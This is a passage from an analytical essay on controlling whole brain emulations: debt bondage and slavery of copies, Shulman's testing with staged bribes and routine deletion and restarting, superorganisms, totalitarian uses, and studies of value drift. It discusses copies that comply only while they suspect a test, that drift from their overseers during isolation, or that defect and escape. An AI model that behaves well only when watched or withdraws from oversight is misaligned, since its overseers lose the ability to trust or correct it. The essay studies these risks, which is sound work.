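Hanson thinks an owner wouldn't need slavery, because debt should be enough. Suppose a copy wakes up owing 10,000 for its training, earns 101 a day and spends 100 on hardware. Paying off the debt would take more than 27 years, even without interest. The copy would be legally free and have a reason to do good work, but its creditor would get everything it earned above the cost of its hardware. Hanson himself says that the harder it is for workers to change jobs, the more they resemble slaves.

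### What test copies would tell the owner

Caplan is right that copying would reveal a worker's ability, which employers now have to guess from interviews and references. If fifty copies of the cryptographer each spend a day on the same cipher, the firm learns what she can do with it, and the result applies to any later copy that starts from the same state. To set a fair quota, though, the owner also has to know how much can be achieved on each new job. That is harder to judge for ciphers than for invoices, because ciphers vary more. A copy that reports no flaw may have been lazy, or the cipher may not have had one.

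Peter McCluskey made a similar point in a comment on Caplan's post. He thought employers would have excellent information only if tasks stayed much the same over long periods of the emulations' own time. If an owner checks once a day on a copy running at 1,000 times human speed, the copy has nearly three years to itself between checks. McCluskey compared its situation to that of a sailor on one of the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, where slavery did not work well. The owner could slow the copies down, but he would get less work out of them. He could also put other emulations in charge, but then he would need a way to control those overseers.

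He could also use copies to check real work. If he has twenty extra copies work on one cipher in every hundred and compares their reports, he adds 20% to his running costs, which is twice the wage he saves in the first row of the table. Checking one in a thousand adds only 2%, and he could make up for the rarer checks with harsher punishments. But some copies will miss a flaw through bad luck, and he will punish them for nothing, as owners with poor information did.

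The comparison also fails if all the copies hold back, which they have a reason to do because a high score raises the quota for every later copy. Soviet factory managers kept output below capacity for the same reason. But Caplan's test copies also have a strong reason to excel, since their lives depend on it. Each would hold back only if it trusted the others to do the same, though such trust is easier for copies than for strangers because copies reason alike.

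Better information would help free employers too. A firm that knows how many flaws a copy usually finds can offer a sensible bonus for each one. The slave owner's remaining advantage is that his workers can't leave. Caplan says the threat to quit has massive effects on how workers and employers divide the gains, which seems right for human workers. The threat would do much less for emulations in Hanson's labour market, where another copy can take over the job at once. If wages are close to running costs, the right to quit brings a free emulation very little extra money, so an owner gains little by taking that right away.

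A reader of Caplan's suggested that slaves should produce at least as much as free workers, because an owner can offer every reward an employer can and also punish. But a promised reward motivates workers only if they expect to get it. A free emulation might be able to sue a dishonest employer, but an enslaved one couldn't sue its owner. The owner could withhold a promised bonus, restart the copy from a state saved that morning, and make the same promise again. An emulation that knew this would have little reason to believe the owner.

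### What history can show about restarted workers

The record of American slavery suggests that coercion can raise output. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, find that the value of output fell after emancipation, because slave owners had forced people to produce more than free workers did. Formerly enslaved people would work in gangs again only for a much higher wage. This supports a positive ΔY for cotton farming, the sort of work where Fenoaltea would expect one.

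It also shows a weakness in Hanson's reliance on efficiency. Hornbeck and Logan calculate the economic gain from freeing one enslaved person as the full cost of slavery to that person minus what the owner pays for their labour. They estimate that emancipation was worth the equivalent of a 4% to 35% rise in US productivity. American slavery was therefore extremely wasteful when everyone's costs are counted. Owners still made money from it because they didn't bear most of those costs, and it took a civil war to stop them. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* applies the history of unfree labour to artificial workers and concludes that unfree labour systems are much worse for growth. That is a reason for a government to forbid them, but an individual owner may still profit.

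Hanson also argues that slaves have usually been a minority, and gives a figure of about 10% of the population for both the Roman Empire and the American South. This is much too low for the South, since enslaved people made up about a third of the population of the slave states before the Civil War, and 13% of the whole country's. Slavery can evidently become very common where the main crop suits it.

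A slave owner who killed a slave lost what he had paid for that person, so he had a reason not to do it. An emulation's owner can restart a worker and so loses almost nothing by deleting a copy, which makes the threat of deletion more believable. The threat might also be less frightening. If Hanson is right that emulations would see the end of a short-lived copy, or "spur", as forgetting, a spur that has been running for an hour won't work much harder to avoid it.

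The owner could still threaten pain, but human slaves remembered what their owners had done to them, and some ran away or took revenge. Restarting a copy from a state saved before the punishment would erase both its grudge and the lesson it was supposed to learn. To preserve the lesson, the owner would have to keep running the punished copy with its grudge, or tell a fresh copy what had happened to the others and hope that it believed him.

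One of Hanson's readers suggested that an owner could raise one emulation in a brutally punishing environment, copy it thousands of times, and only pretend that he would punish the copies. Each copy would wake up already afraid, and the cost of frightening the original would be tiny when divided among them all. Slave owners had to frighten each person separately, so we can't judge from history how well this would work. It would certainly reduce S. But if a faithful emulation responds to fear as a brain does, the copies might be as bad at careful work as frightened people are.

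### Whether docile people do the best work

Caplan's owner would need less of this if he could copy someone who was both docile and very good at the job. Hanson doubts that there are many such people. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he writes that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like, and he challenges Caplan to name any who are. He looked for evidence that slave buyers valued docility and found none, although buyers did pay more for a guarantee that a slave wouldn't run away, which is close to valuing docility. In personality research, docility is part of a trait called passivity. Passive people tend to be more neurotic, somewhat more agreeable and less open to new ideas. Neurotic people are less productive in most jobs, and openness helps in some.

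But these are averages, and a maker needs only one person. If one person in a thousand is docile enough, one in a million is a good enough cryptographer, and the two traits are unrelated, then about eight of the world's eight billion people have both. The maker would still have to find one of them and persuade him to undergo a scan that might kill him. His copies would also have to compete with copies of the best of the world's 8,000 good cryptographers, who is very unlikely to be one of the eight.

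In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson turns this trade-off between talent and docility into an argument against slavery in general. Giving up talent for docility makes sense only if slaves rebel often and do a lot of damage. In that case, an owner loses money to rebellions if he copies the most talented people, and to worse work if he copies docile ones. An employer of free workers has less of either problem.

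Docility might also make the work itself worse. John Hare, who commented on Caplan's blog, once employed a man on work release from prison. The man couldn't afford to disagree with him, because even a baseless complaint would have sent him back to a cell. Hare found him more productive later, when he worked for Hare as a free man. This is one employer's recollection, but the effect is plausible. If the cryptographer's copy is afraid to tell its owner that his specification contains a mistake, it will comply and build the mistake in, whereas a cooperative copy would have warned him.

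Caplan's main counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme. Stalin's scientists couldn't leave the country and feared execution if they failed, and they quickly built a bomb. Hanson asked who would think that torture made the world's most productive people more productive in the long run. Caplan answered that he would, if they weren't free to quit. The Soviet case shows that people can do brilliant work while in fear of their lives, but not how much the fear contributed, because the scientists also had stolen American designs and generous privileges, and many believed their country needed the bomb. Caplan admits that Soviet and Nazi slave labourers usually produced little, but says this was because the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

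Both economists expect employers to copy workaholics. Hanson imagines workers who are agreeable as well as driven, and Caplan imagines workers who would ask for nothing. According to Hanson in *Age of Em Criticism*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander fears that competition would go further and produce emulations that never rest, socialise or let their minds wander from the task. Another of Caplan's readers suggested copying people who enjoy servitude. If makers can find such people, or adjust a copy until it resembles them, they will need to spend very little on wages or threats.

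## Selecting, testing and restarting copies to keep them loyal

Choosing a suitable person only settles how the copy will behave when it first wakes. After that, experiences its original never had may change what it wants. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Carl Shulman, 2010) describes how a maker could obtain emulations with motives he trusts and keep those motives from changing. He starts several copies from one saved state of an emulation, gives them exhaustive psychological tests, puts them in staged situations and observes their software directly. If he is satisfied that they are loyal, he starts more copies from the same state to do the real work. He lets each one work for a short time, then deletes it and starts a fresh one before its values have had time to change.

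Shulman assumes that the copies consent to being replaced by fresh ones. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would rather escape, so the copies' loyalty depends heavily on whose brain the maker scans.

### Choosing the person

*Uploading Brain into Computer*, a paper by three University of Louisville researchers, proposes criteria for choosing the first person to upload. Candidates must be volunteers aged 21 to 65, with the upper limit taken from the rules for pilots. The paper excludes people with brain injuries, dementia, or diagnoses such as schizophrenia or antisocial personality disorder, and anyone convicted of a violent crime. It also excludes the project's staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer and whom the team couldn't judge objectively.

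The project would first advertise as widely as possible and reject plainly unsuitable applicants. The others would take tests of personality, values and intelligence, made a bit long and tedious to put off anyone who wasn't serious. A small group would then live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed. The researchers could see how people behaved outside the tests, and the candidates would have time to think about what they were agreeing to and withdraw.

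The paper's ideal candidate is friendly, charitable and averse to conflict, has been happy for a long time, and cares about other people's welfare but not much about power. The paper also favours people who value self-direction, meaning independent thought and action, because they tend to be happier than people who value conformity. A maker who followed these criteria would probably get a kind, independent-minded emulation that would cooperate with decent aims and argue against bad orders. An employer who wanted docility because it saves money, or a state that wanted obedient spies, would use different criteria.

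The paper offers volunteers a form of immortality, but people who volunteer in order to live forever are badly suited to Shulman's method, which needs people who will accept deletion after an hour or a day of work. Shulman thinks suitable people already exist. Some might regard the end of a short-lived copy as mere forgetting, the attitude Hanson expects of spurs. Others might accept deletion for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would give her life for her country once might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

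A few months in a shared house could show that a candidate for emulation is patient and generous with other people, but not how she would behave on a server among a hundred copies of herself. The maker therefore has to test the copies as well.

### Testing the copies

Since a restarted copy remembers nothing of earlier tests, the maker can repeat them as often as he likes. To find out whether the cryptographer's copy would sell a client's secrets, for example, the firm can start a hundred copies, offer each one a bribe in different circumstances, and count how many accept. The circumstances have to differ because, if the program is deterministic, copies that live through exactly the same day will all do the same thing, and the firm will learn no more than it would from one.

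With enough copies, the firm can measure small risks. If copies betray it on 0.1% of days, there is only about a 5% chance that 3,000 copy-days will pass without a betrayal. A clean record over 3,000 varied days is therefore good evidence that the daily risk is below 0.1%. A hundred copies could produce that record in a month.

However, the tests only show how the copy behaves on days like the staged ones. The copy remembers volunteering for a project that tests people, so it may turn down a bribe out of loyalty or because it suspects a test, and the firm can't tell which. A copy that suspects a test will comply while the suspicion lasts, but the firm wanted one whose motives it could trust. The real work may also bring orders that nobody thought to stage. A copy that has refused a hundred bribes may still stop helping when the firm takes on a government client it despises. Some makers would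 also think it wrong to deceive a copy like this.

Observing the software might help, because the maker can record every simulated neuron, which nobody can do in a living brain. But Shulman doesn't explain how an observer would recognise loyalty in the recording, and neuroscience has no method for it. The maker could begin with copies started from the same state, and compare those that took a bribe with those that refused. He might learn to predict bribe-taking long before he could detect disloyalty in general.

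### When restarting helps

If testing can't rule out a small daily risk of defection, restarting the copy won't reduce that risk when it is the same however long the copy has been running. Suppose a copy has a 0.1% chance of turning against its maker each day. The chance that it stays loyal for a year is 0.999^365, or 69%, so the chance of a defection is about 31%. If the maker instead deletes the copy every night and starts a fresh one every morning, each has a 99.9% chance of staying loyal for its only day. The chance that all 365 do so is again 0.999^365, so the chance of at least one defection is still about 31%.

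Restarting lowers this figure only if the risk grows as a copy gets older. The table shows the chance of at least one defection in a year under a steady risk and two invented alternatives. The rising risk is 0.00055% on a copy's first day and grows by that amount each day, to 0.2% after a year. The early risk is 1% on the first day, because of the shock of waking on a server, and 0.05% on every later day.

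| How often the maker restarts | Steady risk | Rising risk | Early risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31% | 31% | 17% |
| Every 30 days | 31% | 3% | 26% |
| Every 7 days | 31% | 0.8% | 50% |
| Every day | 31% | 0.2% | 97% |

If a copy's risk of defecting rises with age, daily restarts almost eliminate it. If the risk is highest on the first day, daily restarts make a defection nearly certain, because every copy has to live through that day. The maker could avoid this by restarting from a copy saved on its second morning, after it had got over the shock. Nobody knows which pattern emulations would follow. Shulman is worried about rising risk, since he wants to replace copies before experience changes their values. In Egan's fiction, Durham's Copies shut themselves down within minutes of waking, which fits a risk that is highest at the start.

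Restarting also helps even when the risk of a copy turning against its maker stays the same over time, because a copy that turns has less time to act. If it has only a day, it can't carry out a plan that takes a month.

In the short story "Lena", by the writer qntm, an emulation becomes riskier the longer it runs. *A Literary Analysis of "Lena" from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023) describes the story as an imitation Wikipedia article about the first brain scan, a file called MMAcevedo, which follows the file from its rise in popularity in 2031 to its overuse and obsolescence. The man in the file wakes up cheerful and willing to help, which is why so many people want to run him. He does dull work well at first, but his performance drops after a few hundred subjective hours, and then he revolts. Users can avoid the revolt by restarting him from the same cheerful moment, so the file's reputation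 for cooperation comes from copies that haven't yet had time to object. The story is not a forecast. Mercator says that qntm meant to explore dehumanisation and automation, and qntm later published a post called *"Lena" Isn't about Uploading*.

A restarted copy forgets what it has learned. MMAcevedo becomes obsolete partly because he always wakes with the knowledge of 2031. Shulman proposes letting a copy learn what a job requires, saving its new state, and starting later copies from that. But the new state also contains everything else that happened to the copy during training. If risk rises as in the table, copies started from a state saved after 100 days would begin at the risk of the 101st day. A year of daily restarts would then carry an 18% chance of a defection instead of 0.2%, and the maker would have to repeat his tests on each new state. He could instead have copies leave notes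 for their successors, but if each copy leaves five minutes' reading and works a ten-hour day, after 120 days a new copy would need its whole day to read them.

Copies of one state also share any flaw it has. Suppose one candidate in ten, however carefully the maker chooses, would sabotage the firm if ordered to spy on journalists. A firm with 1,000 different employees can expect about 100 saboteurs when it gives the order. A firm with 1,000 copies of one employee has a 90% chance of having none and a 10% chance of having 1,000. The average is the same, but many firms could survive 100 saboteurs and very few could survive 1,000. *Uploading Brain into Computer* favors uploading a team of AI safety researchers together, in case one behaves badly. The maker would then have to test each researcher separately, because a clean record for one is weak evidence about another.

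### Superorganisms and competition

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. Biologists use the same word for colonies of social insects. He expects competition to favour such groups of emulations because they can copy and delete members without anyone objecting.

The simplest gain comes from using people only at their best, since their output varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom. A superorganism could save the cryptographer's state regularly and find the one in which she was sharpest. For each short job it would start a copy from that state and delete it afterwards, much as Hanson's employers use spurs. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods,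 use the most successful as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could experiment with software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery, though most of these would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill.

When wages barely cover running costs, even a modest advantage could be decisive. Suppose an ordinary emulation earns 110 a day on hardware that costs 100 a day, and a superorganism gets twice as much work from the same hardware. The superorganism could pay 150 for the hardware and still make a profit, but the ordinary emulation couldn't afford to run at that price. Superorganisms could also profit more easily from their discoveries. An emulation with a valuable new skill might copy itself until wages for that skill collapsed, whereas members of a superorganism could agree to limit their copies without needing a court to enforce the agreement.

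A government could forbid all this, but Shulman thinks economies of emulations might double every few weeks. A country that allowed superorganisms could then quickly overtake one that didn't, and it might also be more willing to fight. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Attackers who care about their own lives would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace the copies it lost after building new hardware, so the war would be no worse for its members than the deletions that are a routine part of their work.

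Shulman argues that even egoists might want to become more like this. A woman who cares only about her own future selves will care equally about the two copies who are about to continue her life. She can serve both best by making sure they care equally about each other. Unlike the cryptographer's promise to the firm, this wouldn't require the copies to act against what they wanted when they woke, but it would require a reliable way to change what people care about, which nobody has.

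Devotion among copies helps the maker only while they share his aims. If they come to share another aim, such as freeing themselves, he faces a group whose members are willing to die for it.

Hanson replied in October 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He points out that shared values are much more common on a small scale than on a large one. The parts of one brain have more closely matched values than the members of a species do, and a team or firm is more united than a nation. He infers that keeping values matched becomes harder as a system grows. He thinks Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than ours, not that one would include the whole civilisation.

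Hanson's pattern might not apply to copies, because they start out identical, while the people in human teams and nations were different to begin with. He answers that copies who are any good at their jobs won't stay identical, because they adapt to their different tasks. There may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A maker who keeps returning to a single version gets a worker who is the best on average but may be much worse at each task than a specialist. This would matter little for checking invoices, which a fresh copy could do as well as an old one, but much more for reviewing ciphers, if a good reviewer needs years of practice on one family of them.

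Hanson also thinks that making human minds more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have already been fitting them to loyal teams for a very long time. This is plausible but not certain. Evolution also favoured people who looked after their own children and status, and an employer might be able to weaken those concerns without making anyone less clever.

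Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains without such devotion. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and stop when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers lived for centuries with a similar threat of starvation. These terms would select to some extent for people who accept them peacefully, but much less than a superorganism needs. Emulations would need property rights in any case, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort. A copy might resent terms that its original accepted, as the cryptographer's might, but under Hanson's scheme courts would enforce them.

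One of Hanson's readers thought it matters more which values the copies share than how many they share. Copies who all believe that the individual comes first would agree about ethics and compete over everything else, like Armstrong's two nationalists. Shulman's superorganism needs members who put the group's needs, as its leaders define them, above their own lives. Hanson does accept that most workers in a given trade would be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate a little better. Hanson and Shulman are both reasoning from economics and biology, and no experiment could yet show which of them is right.

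### A safeguard that a tyrant could use

A government that could keep a billion copies loyal could also use them to govern. Shulman describes an army, a civil service and a police force staffed with copies made from one saved state. The government replaces each officer after a short period of service, so none has time to develop doubts. It could have one officer for every other resident. Such a government could stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction. It could enforce a liberal constitution, or create what Shulman calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Human dictators have to worry that their soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, but this government could test its soldiers on staged crowds beforehand.

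Restarting could also help governments that distrust each other. Shulman imagines two countries that want to ban a dangerous technology but won't let foreign inspectors into their laboratories. They could form joint inspection teams from copies loyal to each side. The inspectors would send only short, public messages, so that nobody could hide a code in them, and any inspector could raise the alarm alone. The countries would regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they forgot any military secrets they had seen. Both sides could accept such inspectors, although forgetting makes restarted copies worse at ordinary work.

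Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, considers these methods as a route to safer artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. She argues that emulations are a relatively known quantity because they have human values and may care about us, and that people can design safety measures for them in advance. Makers could test someone, return her to the start, test her again, and then put her copies into carefully defined roles. Salamon compares this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. She calls the image dystopic, but counts predictable behaviour among the advantages and says that moral objections might prevent this approach. She also admits that, just as someone who starts to feel differently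 can "reboot from disk", a tyrannical Big Brother could use the same method to keep people's goals as he wanted them.

The tests and restarts work whether or not the maker is a decent person, because they keep an emulation close to whatever state someone has chosen. Shulman expects competition to make that choice worse by pushing makers to adopt changes that raise output even at some risk to a copy's sanity or values. He therefore recommends using careful selection, testing and cultivation to make the first emulations benevolent before that pressure builds, which is sensible advice if the makers are benevolent themselves.

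In the abstract of a related talk, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports that a large majority at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. This is weak evidence, because it comes from an informal poll of people attending the Singularity Summit, a conference for enthusiasts. The idea still has supporters. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) met in Berkeley to ask whether brain research could move fast enough to make a difference. Salamon was least sure that emulation could come first, since better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI.

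If emulation did come first, Salamon thought it could provide a great deal of extra time. The United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. With a similar lead, emulations running a thousand times faster than people would have 4,000 years of their own time to design safety measures. But if their maker restarted them after each of their days, that time would be split into nearly one and a half million separate days, and they would start each one knowing only what was in the saved state and what they had time to read. To benefit from 4,000 years of thought, the maker would have to let them remember it, and he would then be relying on minds far older than any he had tested.

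## How a copy's values could depart from the original's

Memories change people, so a maker who lets a copy keep its memories can't assume that it will go on wanting what its original wanted. Such a change in a mind's values over time is called value drift. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth expects a copy to drift from its original unless somebody takes steps to prevent it. The copy would have to keep studying the original just to know what she currently wanted. He suspects that under most conditions the near-perfect alignment he hopes for would eventually fade into mild concern for her, or sometimes into something worse.

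The copy's wishes could differ from those the cryptographer had on the day of her scan for five reasons. The copy might be faulty from the start. It will have experiences that she doesn't have, and experience changes people. It might run so fast that it experiences centuries with hardly anyone to talk to. Its maker or the copy itself might edit its mind. Or it might think carefully about what matters and reach a new conclusion. Psychologists have studied how people ordinarily change over decades and how crews change during months of isolation, but without an emulation they can't look for copying errors or the effects of editing.

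### Errors in the copy

Some errors, such as an inability to feel bored, would be obvious at once, but others could stay hidden for years. For example, an emulation needs rules for how its connections change as it learns. If those rules were slightly wrong, the copy could match the original on its first day but learn different lessons from the same experiences. Mandelbaum worries that a copy might have the right beliefs but the wrong motives, which would also be hard to detect by asking the copy what it knew.

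The closest thing to a test comes from behavioural replicas, whose scores show how hard it is to tell a likeness of one person from a likeness of people in general. We can't use those scores to estimate how accurate an emulation would be, because a replica goes wrong when the model has too little information about the person or uses it badly, whereas an emulation would go wrong because its builders had left out or mismeasured part of a brain.

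*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. The researchers then had a language model answer as each person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that, in the original results, the replicas reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. The researchers have since rerun the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method reproduced a person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

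| Method | Answers reproduced |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Replica given age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Replica given the interview | 69.4% |
| Replica given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other people's answers, given both | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always giving the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the person, scores 59%. The replicas given both the interview and the survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between that score and a person's own consistency.

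The games are more relevant to cooperation, and there the replicas did much worse. Participants decided how much money to share, whether to trust a partner, and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed replicas missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Replicas given only basic facts missed by 0.27, and guessing the average choice missed by 0.28. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. So two hours of someone's life story didn't help the model predict whether that person would share, trust or cooperate. The replicas also chose whatever earned the most money more often than people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that an earlier scoring found the same weakness,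 with the replicas reaching 83% to 86% of people's own consistency on the survey but only 66% in the games.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each replica from one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to the person and the replica in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The replicas scored 74.8% on a generous measure, which awards 83% for answering 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5. Random answers scored 62.9%, a model given no information about the person scored 73.4%, and one given only basic facts scored 74.6%. The replicas mostly answered as a typical person would. Replicas of people who gave unusually high answers had only a weak tendency to give unusually high answers too, with a correlation of 0.20 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

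Later replicas are more individual. The best-informed ones in Park's rerun agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) raised the share of exactly correct answers from 57.3% to 62.3% by using a program to select which of a person's earlier answers were relevant to each new question, so part of the problem was how models used the information they had. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models' personality predictions still stayed close to the population average. It warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured the individual.

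For an employer who wants to know about loyalty, this warning is the most important result. Suppose 95 people in 100 would refuse to sell a client's secrets. Replicas that always refused would be right about those 95 but wouldn't show which five would sell. The surveys also ask for opinions when little depends on the answer. *Identity from the Outside* points out that the test of 1,052 people compared recorded answers, without asking anyone who knew them well to judge the replicas or following the replicas over time. Loyalty depends on what someone does after years of dull work or a broken promise, and no survey has tested a replica in either situation.

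A maker who gave the same survey to an emulation could miss a real change in its values, because people change about 31 of their 150 answers within two weeks for no important reason. If the cryptographer's copy had lost some of her guilt about breaking promises, this might alter three or four answers, and nobody would notice them among the other changes.

### Ordinary change over a lifetime

Even a perfect copy would change over time, as people do. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to roughly the bottom fifth. Openness to experience fell by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness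 rose by 0.48.

These averages don't show whether a person who was unusually dependable when young stays that way. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) examined this over 63 years. Teachers had rated 1,208 Scottish pupils on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. Of these pupils, 174 rated themselves on the same six at age 77, and each also asked someone who knew them well to rate them. Simple correlations showed no significant stability in any of the characteristics. A more complex analysis, which allowed for differences between raters, found significant stability only in how steady people's moods were.

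This exaggerates how much an adult copy would change, because 14-year-olds are still growing up and their teachers weren't the people who rated them later. Harris and colleagues also describe studies that began in adulthood. Among Harvard graduates tested at about 22 and 67, the correlations for three traits were between 0.19 and 0.38. Among men tested in middle age and again 30 years later, they ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. A maker who wanted a copy that changed slowly would probably do better to scan a 50-year-old than a 22-year-old.

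Values are distinct from personality, and there is much less evidence about them. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only two earlier studies that followed adults' values over a substantial part of their lives. One of them, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), tracked a group of German peace activists for 18 years and a sample of the general population for 26. All the values measured kept changing until about age 40. People came to care more about order, tradition and helping others, and less about success and power. An employer might welcome these changes in a copy, unless the job required ambition.

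A copy's values might not change the way a person's do, because it would live a different kind of life. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three possible sources of change in adults' values: events that affect a whole society, such as wars; physical decline; and personal events, such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. A copy has no ageing body unless somebody simulates one, and it may never marry or retire. That could make its values more stable than ours. But it might also watch a hundred copies of itself disappear in an afternoon, and we can't learn from studies of humans how that would affect it.

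People are also poor judges of how much they will change, which makes the cryptographer's promise to the firm riskier than she thinks. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted their change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds, which cover the same decade of life. Young, middle-aged and older people all predicted less change than people ten years older reported. One of the studies asked 2,717 people about ten basic values, such as success and security. The gap in that study was smaller among older participants but still present among those over 50.

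Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of what they used to be like, which may have exaggerated how much they had changed. The original paper partly answers this for personality with a separate survey that measured 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity between the two real measurements was 0.52. It was 0.51 between people's present and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their present and predicted ones. So people seem to have remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little. However, the two groups took different personality tests, and the paper has no such check for values.

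### Centuries at high speed

A copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience the four-year lead that Salamon imagined as 4,000 years, about the time from the middle Bronze Age to now. The next table shows how soon such a copy would go beyond anything observed in people.

| Human record | Length | Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Longest simulated space mission described here | 520 days | 12.5 hours |
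| Longest study of values described here | 26 years | 9.5 days |
| Study of personality from 14 to 77 | 63 years | 23 days |
| Longest human life | 122 years | 45 days |

Every prediction about the copy after the first seven weeks is therefore an extrapolation, and small differences in the assumptions eventually produce very different predictions. Suppose the copy's values move one unit from their starting point in its first subjective decade. In one scenario, each later decade adds half as much movement as the decade before. In another, each later decade adds a full unit in a random direction. After six decades, the values have moved 1.97 units in the first scenario and typically about 2.45 in the second, a difference that a lifelong study of human beings could hardly detect. After 4,000 years, they have still moved less than 2 units in the first scenario, but typically about 20 in the second.

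The human evidence slightly favours the first scenario, because personality becomes more stable with age. But most people's jobs, homes and friendships also become more settled as they get older, and we don't know how much of the stability comes from the brain and how much from these circumstances. A faithful copy of a brain would also forget, so after a thousand years it might remember the cryptographer's daughter about as well as most of us remember being three.

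High speed would isolate it too. If the original took one minute to type a message, the copy would wait nearly 17 hours for it. The copy could slow down to talk to her, but then it would get less work done. Or other fast copies could keep it company, like a crew on a long voyage.

Crews become more distant from the people who direct them. In *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021) studied six people who spent 120 days in sealed chambers in Moscow on a simulated trip to the moon. The crew could telephone mission control during the first and last ten days. In between, every message took five minutes to arrive. They made 320 calls in the first period and 34 in the last. Over the four months, they also spoke less about their problems, asked for less, and grew closer to one another.

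The researchers call this detachment. They had seen it before in Mars-500, the 520-day simulation also studied in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014). The six-man crew increasingly based its decisions on its own knowledge, values and goals. It sometimes didn't give mission control the information needed to make good decisions, and each side became dissatisfied with the other. But the crew had also learned that it could solve problems alone without harming the mission. If a fast copy went silent in the same way, its maker might be unable to tell whether the copy had stopped caring or just no longer needed help.

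Some of the change may be in values themselves. In *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, Sandal and Smith (2026) had twelve astronauts fill in a questionnaire about their values before launch, every 30 days in orbit and once after they returned. The missions lasted 168 to 215 days. The astronauts' concern for the welfare of people close to them fell at first and rose again towards the end, while their interest in power and pleasure rose and then fell. Twelve men are too few to establish a general pattern, but their values shifted within months even though space agencies had carefully selected and trained them.

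The astronauts also knew roughly when they were going home. Their concern for others may have recovered because the end was near, so a copy with no return date might not recover. Solitary confinement is a closer parallel to a copy that has no company. *Shedding Light on "the Hole"* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on psychological symptoms and deaths among prisoners who had been through it. But a prisoner's symptoms don't show whether his values have changed, because he can become depressed and stay loyal to his friends, or come to hate the guards while staying healthy.

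### Edits and upgrades

Psychologists already try to change people's values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* describes a 30-minute exercise meant to make people care more about others. Participants read about the benefits of helping, ticked off kind things they had done, described one of them, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. They could have disagreed at any point. Someone who edits an emulation's simulated neurons could change its values without persuading it, and the copy might not know about the change.

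An edit could also change values by accident. Suppose the firm makes the cryptographer's copy immune to boredom so that it can check ciphers all day. If boredom also led her to wonder why a designer had chosen an odd constant, the copy will miss flaws that she would have caught. If boredom also made her think about her daughter, the copy may care less about the girl. Nobody knows enough about the brain to rule out such side effects. The firm couldn't rely on the copy's opinion of the edit, because a copy that no longer gets bored will probably be glad of the change.

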